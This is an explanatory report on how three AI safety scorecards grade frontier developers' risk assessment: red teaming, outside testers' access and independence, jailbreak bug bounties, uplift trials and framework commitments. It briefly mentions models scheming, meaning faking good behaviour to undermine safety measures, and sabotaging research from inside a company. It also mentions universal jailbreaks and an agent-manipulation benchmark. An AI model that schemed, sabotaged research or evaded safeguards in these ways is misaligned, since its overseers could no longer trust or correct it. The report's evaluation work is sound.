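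xAI reported results on a handful of tests, mostly public benchmarks, and compared them with other models' results. It had nothing on AI research. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations at all. Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute noted that this had nothing to do with risk assessment.

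### How hard they tried

The elicitation indicator covers how clearly a company explains its elicitation methods, such as giving the model more reasoning time, more attempts, better tools or extra training.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described all of these methods except the extra training, and each also tested or supplied a version of its model that refuses less. Google used its most powerful reasoning mode, tools and multi-turn prompts. The elicitation sheet doesn't mention a less restricted version of Gemini, although Google told the institute that outside testers could work with the relevant safety filters off. The sheet lists only one method for xAI, testing a version without safeguards, and the reviewers considered xAI's elicitation weak.

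The number of attempts matters here too. In some of its hacking tests, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, a measure known as pass@12. Meta reported results on Cybench for anything from one attempt to 30. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge each time, and the attempts are independent, then its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ:

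| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 30 | 96% |

The same model could look harmless or dangerous depending on *k*, the number of attempts. An attacker who can easily check whether an attack worked will keep trying, so a high *k* is often more realistic.

### Two indicators with no current evidence

Human uplift trials and independent review of safety evaluations are both blank, or nearly so, for all nine companies.

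The institute wants uplift trials to be controlled studies, preferably of a model without safety filters, and wants companies to publish the methods and findings. Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, but none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomized trial since the GPT-5 system card, and Meta and xAI mention none.

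Google's case depends on how the institute classifies the evidence. Panoplia Laboratories, with funding from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, ran a randomized trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological threats. The control group had only the internet. The institute lists the trial under uplift trials as earlier work on an older model, but it also counts the preliminary results among the biology tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google also ran a controlled study of how much its model changes people's beliefs. The institute classified that study under manipulation, which seems right because it measures the model's effect on its targets, not how much the model helps an attacker.

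One reviewer called the missing trials "a big threat vector". Trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic described its two models as similar in many respects, so it may be unreasonable to expect a new trial for every release. But companies now release models so often that an exemption for minor updates could easily become permanent.

"Independent review" means that outside experts check whether the developer reported its own evaluations accurately, tested well enough, and drew reasonable conclusions. This differs from outside testing, where people run their own tests. A good outside test of a model's hacking skills doesn't show whether the developer misread its own biology results. The Future of Life Institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for every company.

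An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer will have to publish a redacted report. But the auditor will judge whether the developer has met its obligations under its own safety framework, so a developer whose framework promises only weak tests could pass by carrying them out.

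As worded, the scale requires strong independent review for an A, so no company could have earned that grade in 2026. The differences between companies must come almost entirely from the other four indicators and any credit the reviewers gave for earlier uplift trials.

### Who tested the models before release, and on what terms

The indicator on external testing is the closest to what people usually mean by a company hiring a red team. The institute judges the testers' independence by their affiliation, choice of methods, access to the model and freedom to publish. Much of the evidence comes from the survey.

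This part of the survey has seven questions, although its heading gives the number as six. That probably explains why the institute gives the total as 34 in one place and 35 in another. For 2026, the institute changed the opening questions to ask companies about each tester's financial and governance ties to them and whether the tester depends on them commercially. It wanted to record all outside testing while judging its independence separately.

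Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no such testing, so it skipped the remaining questions. The other four companies' answers are below. CAISI and AISI are the US and UK government institutes that test AI models.

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model? | CAISI, AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Eight companies and groups, including Scale AI, Apollo Research and Irregular | AISI |
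| What ties do the testers have to the company? | Names those without ties | Checks each tester's independence; pays for their time | No answer | No answer |
| What was the deepest access? | A version trained without refusals | Safety filters off | A version trained without refusals | No answer |
| What was the longest continuous access? | Over two weeks | Over two weeks | No answer | No answer |
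| Who may publish the findings? | Depends on the tester | Google publishes its own summary | No answer | AISI, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also publishes a summary |
| Were there limits on queries? | Higher than the public's, but capped | Higher than the public's, but capped | Higher than the public's, but capped | No answer |
| Does the company keep the testers' queries? | Not if they ask, where feasible | No | No answer | No answer |

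In 2025, Google lost a point on the FMTI because it did not name its outside testers to the FMTI team. It named three for FLI's index, but it keeps the final say over what its model cards include about their findings.

OpenAI gave by far the most detail. In its answer on ties, it lists only CAISI, AISI and the nonprofit METR as having no financial ties to it and no commercial dependence on it. For Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, it claims only that there are no governance ties. The answer does not mention Gray Swan or FAR.AI, which tried to find jailbreaks that work on any question. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it lacked capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. That leaves CAISI and AISI, both government institutes, as the only organizations that tested GPT-5.5 and, by OpenAI's account, had no financial,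 commercial or governance ties to the company.

Commercial dependence is worth asking about because a company that depends on testing contracts may hesitate to embarrass a customer. Payment does not make a tester dishonest, however. OpenAI and Google both state that payment never depends on the results, and requiring testers to work for free would exclude most skilled testers.

OpenAI ticked five publication arrangements, one of which lets testers publish without its approval, but it explained that this one applies only to tests they run after the model's release. Testers need OpenAI's permission to publish results from before release, which fall under a nondisclosure agreement. METR published an earlier assessment under such terms and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed the assessment's conclusions.

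Some of the eight organizations on Meta's list did not test the model in the ordinary sense. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped model threats, design experiments and interpret results. That work is useful, but counting every name on the list would overstate the amount of red teaming.

Anthropic answered two of the seven questions and referred the institute to its system cards for more information. In those cards, the institute found that AISI had also studied an unreleased version for signs of misalignment, with full access to the model's written reasoning. The blank answers left the reviewers with little information, but they don't prove that Anthropic gave its testers poor terms. xAI didn't return the survey, and the institute found nothing about outside testing in xAI's model card.

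The survey also covers whether outside testers finished before the company's own staff began using the model widely. The timing matters if a model can do damage from inside the company, for example by sabotaging research. OpenAI answered that the testers finished afterward, and Meta that they finished before. In its main text, the Future of Life Institute criticizes OpenAI's answer and describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing, although Meta's better answer appears in the appendices.

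### Bug bounties

For this indicator, the institute looks mainly at flaws in a model's behavior, including those found through "red-teaming initiatives", and gives little weight to ordinary software bugs.

- **Anthropic** runs a private program through the platform HackerOne and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that defeats its safeguards across many harmful biology questions. It covers some conventional security flaws too.
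- **OpenAI** offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions, with smaller rewards possible for partial success. The program ran from April 23 to June 22, 2026, and people had to apply or receive an invitation.
- **Google** pays up to $20,000 for AI-related vulnerabilities and abuse in its products. Nearly anyone can take part.
- **Meta** pays up to $30,000, but only for privacy and security problems such as extracting a model's training data.
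- **xAI** pays up to $20,000 for conventional security flaws, and explicitly excludes the model's behavior and AI safety problems.

The four other companies have no public program that the institute could find.

xAI's bug bounty program should earn almost no credit under the institute's own definition, and Meta's only slightly more. Yet the institute highlights as progress that Meta's bug bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors". This contradicts the sheet that the reviewers used, so either the sheet is out of date or the praise is wrong.

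Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI programs must sign nondisclosure agreements, reasonably, since a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons is itself dangerous. But outsiders learn only that the programs exist and what they pay, and may never learn how many people succeeded. The reviewers could not have known the final result of OpenAI's program, because it was still running when they got their sheets. Google lets researchers decide when to disclose, but they must give notice first and can lose the reward for publishing something that puts users in immediate danger.

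### Why OpenAI leads with the same grade as two others

The institute names OpenAI the leader in Risk Assessment, for its "broader evaluation suite and diverse engagement with external testing". Anthropic leads the other five domains. The institute does not publish the domain scores behind the letter grades, but OpenAI's lead must be fairly small, since all three top companies have a C+. If the institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter, as its overall grades suggest, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, so the gap is less than 0.4 points.

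The evidence on outside testing supports OpenAI's position. OpenAI named more testers than Google or Anthropic and explained their terms more fully than anyone else. Two reviewers also considered its coverage of risks the broadest, which is harder to confirm because OpenAI has no entry under manipulation, while Anthropic and Google both do. The reviewers were free to focus on the number of tests for each hazard, where OpenAI does well, or to give manipulation little weight, and they may have done either.

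One reviewer praised Anthropic for its tests of automated research and scheming, but the company was also criticized for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Google ranked slightly lower because its model card was less detailed. The reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing than before, but criticized it for leaving out manipulation. They saw "gaping holes" in xAI's work and found almost nothing to assess at the bottom four companies.

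Meta's D+ seems a little harsh, since a D on the scale means no external review. Meta had several outside testers, gave at least one a version without refusals, and had them finish before its staff used the model widely. The missing terms could justify the grade. So could reading "external review" as a check on the company's own evaluations, which Meta lacks, but Google and Anthropic lack that too.

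Some of the criticism applied to all nine companies. One panelist found the industry's definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and saw no discussion of how companies choose which risks to test for. The panel also warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market a product as safer than its rivals when the difference on the largest risks is marginal. Open-ended red teaming would make testing less narrow, but the index has no separate indicator for it in this domain.

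Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral objects to the index's whole approach, arguing that it penalizes open-weight models, whose users can add safety controls to suit their own needs. That complaint may be fair for other domains, such as the one that counts protections against removing a model's safeguards, but it is a weak defense against an F for Risk Assessment. A company can still test a model before releasing its weights and publish the results, and it arguably has more reason to, because it can't take the weights back.

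### Why Information Sharing is the wrong place to look

The AI Safety Index counts the results of safety tests, including red teaming, toward Risk Assessment rather than Information Sharing, even though the institute describes Risk Assessment as being about what companies do. The ten Information Sharing indicators cover system prompts, published rules for a model's behavior, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying, among other things.

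The two grades can differ considerably. Anthropic got a B+ for Information Sharing, the highest grade in the index, although it left most of the questions on external testing blank. One of the ten indicators is whether a company took part in the survey, which Anthropic did. The scale for Information Sharing mentions cooperation with external evaluations, so some reviewers may have considered outside testing there too. FLI sets no fixed weights and doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so outsiders can't tell whether they did.

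Results from standardized attacks count toward yet another domain, Current Harms. One of its benchmarks, Agent Red Teaming, measures how easily attackers can misuse or manipulate AI agents, and lower scores are better. GPT-5.5 scored 41.5, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68 and Grok 4.3 scored 90.1. These are some of the most direct red-team results in the index, but they don't formally count toward the Risk Assessment grade.

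### What a grade in Risk Assessment is worth

The six domains count equally toward the overall score. Anthropic's letter grades correspond to 2.3 for Risk Assessment, 2.7 for Current Harms, 2.7 for Safety Frameworks, 1.3 for Existential Safety, 3.0 for Governance and Accountability, and 3.3 for Information Sharing. These average 2.55, but the published overall score is 2.66.

The gap comes from rounding. The institute averages the exact domain scores, while readers see only letters, and it appears to round every score down to the next letter. The same calculation comes out too low for all nine companies, as it should if that is what happened:

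| Company | Average of the six published letters | Published score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F |

If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade instead of rounding down, six of the nine overall grades would be higher. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Mistral would be the only company to fail. The institute grades OpenAI's 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in its table of results and a C+ in the accompanying text.

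Better testing can't raise a company's overall grade by much. If OpenAI's Risk Assessment grade rose from a C+ to an A and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by 0.22 to 0.28 points, enough to move it from a C to a C+. If it stopped testing and every reviewer gave it an F on Risk Assessment, its overall score would drop by 0.38 to 0.45 points, and its grade would fall to a C-.

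## How does SaferAI score red teaming?

SaferAI gives a company credit for red teaming only if the company commits to it in its safety framework, so even detailed red-team results in a system card don't count. In 2026, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on open-ended red teaming. Eight got 0%, and none got more than 10%. Open-ended red teaming is worth just 5 points in 100, however. SaferAI also scores commitments to stress-test safeguards and to bring in outside testers, and a few companies do better on those.

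### From grades out of 5 to 65 criteria

Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted its ratings to set a clear standard for how companies handle the risks of AI as it becomes more powerful and widely used. SaferAI took much of that standard from other industries, which have refined their risk management methods for decades. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, SaferAI's introduction to the ratings, notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had written their frameworks without explicitly referring to those methods.

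In the first ratings, in October 2024, a company needed more than 4 out of 5 for "strong" risk management, and Anthropic led with 2.2. Red teaming described in a research paper could still earn credit then, because SaferAI had not yet narrowed its evidence to the frameworks. The present 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, which covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm;
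- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds it sets;
- risk treatment, which covers safeguards, evidence that they work, and monitoring;
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks the decisions, and what the company tells outsiders.

Every criterion has a checklist of things the framework should contain, and the scorers choose from seven levels:

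| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgment with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign of planning, but sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | An exemplary account in every respect |

SaferAI puts the levels closer together at the ends because it thinks telling a passing mention from silence takes more precision than separating two middling efforts. Semafor described 100% as exemplary implementation, and SaferAI's own wording also refers to implementation. But the scorers read only the company's framework, so they can score only the implementation described there.

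One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. They read over 100 pages of frameworks and published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores and suggesting improvements, so a reader who disagrees with a score can look up the reasons for it.

SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that a safety case (its argument that a model's risks are acceptable) "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which is a weaker commitment and leaves out red teaming. SaferAI therefore lowered Google DeepMind's score for monitoring whether safeguards still work. Google DeepMind still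 scored 75% on that criterion, the highest of the twelve companies, because its competitors had written even less about it.

### Open-ended red teaming is worth 5 points

SaferAI scores red teaming under a part of risk identification it calls "identification of unknown risks (open-ended red teaming)". To score well, a company has to commit to looking for kinds of risk it doesn't already monitor. Most of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Skilled attempts to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse don't count, because that risk is already monitored.

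The Future of Life Institute reproduced SaferAI's table of weights and scores from July 2025. Risk identification was worth 25% of the total, and open-ended red teaming was worth 20% of that, or 5 points in 100. SaferAI divided the 5 points between work by the company's own staff (70%) and work by third parties (30%), and then divided each of those again:

| Criterion | Weight within its group | Points out of 100 | OpenAI's score | OpenAI's points |
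|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: adequate method, including resources, time and access to the model | 70% | 2.45 | 0% | 0 |
| Staff: expertise to identify hazards | 30% | 1.05 | 10% | 0.105 |
| Third parties: expertise to identify hazards | 33% | 0.495 | 0% | 0 |
| Third parties: adequate resources, time and access to the model | 33% | 0.495 | 10% | 0.0495 |
| Third parties: promise not to interfere with their findings | 34% | 0.51 | 0% | 0 |
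| Total | | 5 | 3% | 0.15 |

OpenAI got 3% of the available credit for two bare acknowledgments, which added about 0.15 points to its overall score. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got 0% on all five criteria.

The method used by a company's own staff counts for almost half of the 5 points. A company that promised outside experts every advantage, but promised no search by its own staff, could earn at most 1.5 points. By contrast, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute both score outside testing, but neither has an indicator for open-ended work by a company's own staff.

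By 2026, SaferAI had extended the ratings to twelve companies, and the results on this part were hardly better. Four companies got 10%. Amazon and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, were presumably two of them, because they had signaled that red teaming might reveal new risks. NVIDIA, which had written that it may test for "emerging risks", was probably another. SaferAI found no company that said it aimed to discover previously unidentified categories of risk.

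Such a commitment is easy to write. OpenAI made one in the first version of its framework, where it promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and conceded that the existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". To score 75%, a company would presumably also need to state who searches for new risks, how often, for how long, and with what access to the model.

Five points are enough to change the companies' ranking. In 2026, Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%. If the weights are the same as in 2025, a commitment to open-ended red teaming that scored 50% would have added at least 2 points to OpenAI's total and put it first.

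### Red teaming under other headings

A company can also earn credit for red teaming in the other three dimensions and elsewhere in risk identification. These are the most relevant criteria, with the highest score that any company got in 2026:

| Commitment | Highest score | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Use red-team findings to revise its account of how harm could occur | 10% or less | — |
| Set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | 10% or less | — |
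| Prove that safeguards against misuse meet the company's standard | 25% | Six companies, including Anthropic and Meta |
| Have outsiders verify those safeguards | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
| Bring out a model's full abilities during evaluations | 90% | OpenAI |
| Have outsiders repeat capability evaluations | 50% | Anthropic |
| Have outsiders repeat stress tests of safeguards | 50% | Anthropic |
| Let outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | — |
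| Look for new risks after release | 50% | Meta |
| Submit to outside audit or review | 90% | G42 |

In July 2025, only the first of these had "red teaming" in its title, and it was worth 0.6 points. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10% on it, or 0.06 points, and xAI scored zero.

Companies score low on measurable standards, which weakens any promise to test their safeguards against attacks. SaferAI's example of such a standard is that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time, but no company has committed to a figure like that. Without one, a company whose red team breaks through in 2% of attempts can call the result a pass or a failure, and outsiders have no standard to judge it by.

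Some developers also limit their commitments to stress tests. Meta promises to stress-test its safeguards against misuse, but only for models that it is not considering for external release, which leaves out the models that the public will be able to attack. OpenAI got 25% for outside verification of its safeguards because it promises to work with third parties only if it considers this necessary and if good testing is available.

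All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. OpenAI's score, at least, matches its practice, since testers need its permission to publish pre-release test results.

xAI's record is harder to follow. In February 2025, it committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the version it published that August, it wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. SaferAI lowered several scores and concluded that no commitment to external testing of safeguards remained. Yet it still credits xAI with 25%, under repeat evaluations by outsiders, for a fairly firm commitment to expert red teaming. The two statements sit awkwardly together, unless the remaining commitment concerns something other than safeguards.

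A developer can also score highly for outside audits when the auditor doesn't have to judge the quality of its red teaming. Anthropic got 75% for promising a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer would check only whether the company had followed its own procedures. Cohere, a Canadian developer, got 25% partly for working with external red teams, although this is closer to actual red teaming than a review of procedures is.

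### The twelve results

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% | 49% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 24% | 38% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% | 15% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% | 12% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 28% | 25% | 13% |
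| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 14% | 23% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median score is 18%. Low scores are not surprising in themselves, because the criteria describe what SaferAI would expect of a mature high-risk industry such as aviation or nuclear power. SaferAI therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting commitments that others have already made.

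Elsewhere SaferAI gives that figure as 51%. The difference comes from risk analysis and evaluation, where it puts the best possible combined score at 39% in one place and 28% in another. The higher number is more plausible because OpenAI alone scored 28% on that dimension, despite scoring 10% on a criterion about security standards where G42 scored 90%. Combining the best scores should therefore give more than 28%.

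AI developers have made almost no good commitments on open-ended red teaming that others could copy. If the best score for it is about 10%, a company that adopted every good commitment in the industry would still miss about 4.5 of the 5 points available, which is about a tenth of the gap between 54% and 100%.

SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third. G42 also got some of the highest marks for individual commitments, including the 90% for outside audits. SaferAI's role in writing the framework is a conflict of interest, so G42's rank deserves less weight. The high marks could still be innocent, because a company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally write what SaferAI looks for.

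The table leaves out companies that have not published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) pledged at the Seoul summit to publish one but had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment, while Alibaba and DeepSeek made no pledge. Cohere's 8% is therefore the lowest score only among companies that published a framework.

Some scores changed between July 2025 and 2026 for reasons other than new promises. Meta's score for risk modeling, which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm, fell from 69% to 41%, but SaferAI names only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks while it was working on the assessment. Either the scorers revised their opinion of the same text or they measured it differently. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, but it renumbered some of the risk modeling criteria and may have changed their weights. Meta's overall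 score fell only from 22% to 21%, so the totals seem steadier than the parts, which is a reason for caution with a score as specific as the one for open-ended red teaming.

### Should a rater score promises?

SaferAI leaves out system cards and research papers for three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. Large companies publish far more than small ones, so they would have more chances to earn credit. And system cards vary so much in detail, even between models from the same company, that SaferAI doubted it could compare them consistently. A more general argument for written promises is that if a company specifies its tests and responses before a dangerous model exists, its own staff, regulators and the public can object in time and later check whether it kept its word.

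One objection to this scoring is that a company may do more than it promises. Google, for example, reports that independent groups did unstructured red teaming on an early version of Gemini. That sounds much like the third-party work SaferAI is looking for, but SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 0% for it in its July 2025 table.

SaferAI accepts that it may underrate companies that have strong practices but publish few details about them. It replies that it chose practices companies *should* document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of whether outsiders can hold a company to account, but a weaker defence of them as a measure of how safe its models are. It is most convincing for open-ended red teaming, because a company could promise to look for unknown risks without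 revealing anything dangerous, even if it might have good reasons to keep the findings secret.

A company may also do less than it promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI's method can't detect this, or a well-described process that works badly. For example, a company could earn credit for outside audits and then hire auditors with little expertise. Promises may also be easiest to make for companies that never expect to carry them out. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that the leading developers could learn from these companies, but acknowledges that developers further from the frontier face less pressure to do what they have written.

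Frameworks are also less lasting than SaferAI's first reason implies. xAI's commitment to external red teams disappeared within about six months. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company replaced that version on February 24, 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version does not commit Anthropic to pause unilaterally. Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so one company holding back alone may achieve little. SaferAI gives Anthropic credit for explaining the change at length, which other companies had not done when they weakened their frameworks.

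SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and SaferAI hopes that such penalties will lead companies to follow their frameworks. But the penalties also give companies' lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will" in those frameworks, because a company can't be fined for failing to do something it only said it might do.

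## How did AI Lab Watch score risk assessment?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch scorecard by himself from 2024 until September 2025, gave risk assessment more weight than any other category, at 27% of a company's overall score. On July 13, 2025, the home page of AI Lab Watch (2025) listed risk assessment scores of 44% for Anthropic, 32% for OpenAI, 29% for Google DeepMind, 1% each for Meta, xAI and Microsoft, and 0% for DeepSeek.

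Unlike SaferAI, Stein-Perlman could give credit for tests that a company had run and reported. In 2025 he started a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine whether the test results supported the companies' conclusions.

### From a list of actions to a percentage

Stein-Perlman worried that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he chose the actions on his list with that danger in mind. He grouped these criteria into categories and weighted them by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much a score on them would reveal. A criterion he thought important could therefore still get a low weight if it was hard to measure from outside.

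Points pass up through two levels. Suppose a criterion made up a fifth of the risk assessment category (an invented figure). A company that went from nothing to full marks on it would gain 20 points in the category and 5.4 points overall. The second step looks like this for Anthropic in July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points toward the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
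| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
| Total | 100% | | 27.47 |

The site showed this as 27%. "Scheming" here means that a model fakes good behavior and undermines safety measures in order to gain power.

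Seven companies had scores:

| Company | Risk assessment | Points toward the total | Sharing information on risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 11.9 | 35% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 7.8 | 13% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 8.6 | 32% | 17% |
| Meta | 1% | 0.3 | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 1% | 0.3 | 28% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 1% | 0.3 | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 | 0% | 1% |

Google DeepMind's 21% was 20% in another version of the scorecard. OpenAI did slightly better than Google DeepMind on risk assessment but finished behind it overall, mainly because Google DeepMind published more safety research and had done more planning. Most of Meta's 5% also came from safety research. xAI got 28% for sharing information on risks but almost nothing for assessing them, so the two categories measure different things.

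### What he counted as good testing

For the risk assessment category, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to run dangerous-capability evaluations and human uplift trials and, if a model wasn't yet dangerous, to find out how close it was. He also wanted them to prepare ways of checking whether a model would behave well when the stakes were high. Red teaming meant to break a model's safeguards fits better under misuse prevention, which had less than half the weight of risk assessment.

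He had explained what he expected of such tests in a 2024 post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*. For each area of danger, he wrote, a company should decide what level of ability would be alarming and translate that level into a test score, at least while it argues that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. The company should also run its most important or cheapest tests on smaller models to forecast how the next, larger one will do.

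AI Lab Watch said that before deployment, a company should offer its model to outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, and the UK and US government institutes. The evaluators should at least get a version that doesn't refuse requests and has no filters, and ideally they could also train it further. The company should let them publish their results, and preferably consider those results in its own risk assessment.

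*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* rated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "fine" at reporting their methods and results, with Google DeepMind the best of the three. It rated all three poor at giving outsiders access before deployment, with Google DeepMind the worst. It also recommended better elicitation at all three, and tests at OpenAI and Anthropic of whether a model is capable of scheming.

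The first version of the scorecard had a criterion for whether developers gave third parties access to test models for dangerous capabilities. In the comments on the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader suggested that Google DeepMind deserved credit because it was reportedly the only developer to have let the UK institute test a model before release. Stein-Perlman replied that Google DeepMind didn't deserve much credit, because the institute seemed to have had access only to a version with safety training and filters in place.

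### Complaints about the weights and the single author

At launch, Stein-Perlman described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He had hoped to attract public attention but had realized some weeks earlier that he wouldn't. He told a reader that a scorecard would need a credible organization behind it, criteria that more people agreed with, and recognized experts who scored by a set process to get that attention. He expected somebody else to make one soon. The Future of Life Institute, which had a panel of outside experts, published its first index that December.

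One reader of the launch post thought the weights favored worries about rogue AI. The reader pointed out that an outsider could assess red teaming, yet a developer got twice as many points for having someone work on "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Stein-Perlman later redid the content from scratch but kept this emphasis. In July 2025, scheming had the second-highest weight, and no company scored above 8% on it.

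The ranking did not depend much on the weights. If all seven categories had counted equally, Anthropic would have scored about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, which is the same order. Google DeepMind was well ahead of Anthropic only on planning. Planning would have to count for about 39% of the total instead of 6%, with the other weights reduced in proportion, for Google DeepMind to rank first.

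The scores themselves are a bigger problem. In 2024, a reader objected that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but couldn't find objective criteria to show this using public information. In the July 2025 version, Google DeepMind did lead on security, with 5%. When he announced the revised scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Presumably 100% means that a company does everything on Stein-Perlman's list, which isn't the same as being safe. On the site, he called the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls", and he endorsed the site's text more than its numbers.

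### Do the results support the conclusions?

For AI Safety Claims Analysis, Stein-Perlman read the companies' model cards and compared each company's conclusions about dangerous capabilities with the evidence it gave. Stein-Perlman checked whether the company had explained which result would change its conclusion, whether it had compared the model with human experts, and whether it had tried hard enough to bring out what the model could do.

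He introduced the site in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* with examples that he described as cherry-picked. These were his main objections:

| Company and model | The company's position | Stein-Perlman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Close to helping novices create known biological threats, but not there yet | The model did as well as human experts or better on most of the tests, and OpenAI didn't explain why that was safe |
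| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Can't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours | Weak elicitation on at least one test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No dangerous cyber capabilities | Good tests, but probably weak elicitation, and no stated threshold |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Tested for biological and cyber threats | Meta didn't share the results |
| xAI | Would test at some later point | No tests for dangerous capabilities |

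OpenAI used four biology tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. It acknowledged that o3 was close to the ceiling on the first, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat the human experts. Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that these results seemed to suggest dangerous capabilities and certainly didn't rule them out. The second claim is easier to accept, because answering questions about a protocol isn't the same as carrying it out in a laboratory, so high scores don't prove that a novice with the model could make a weapon. But OpenAI needed to support its own claim that the model fell short, and it hadn't explained how it knew.

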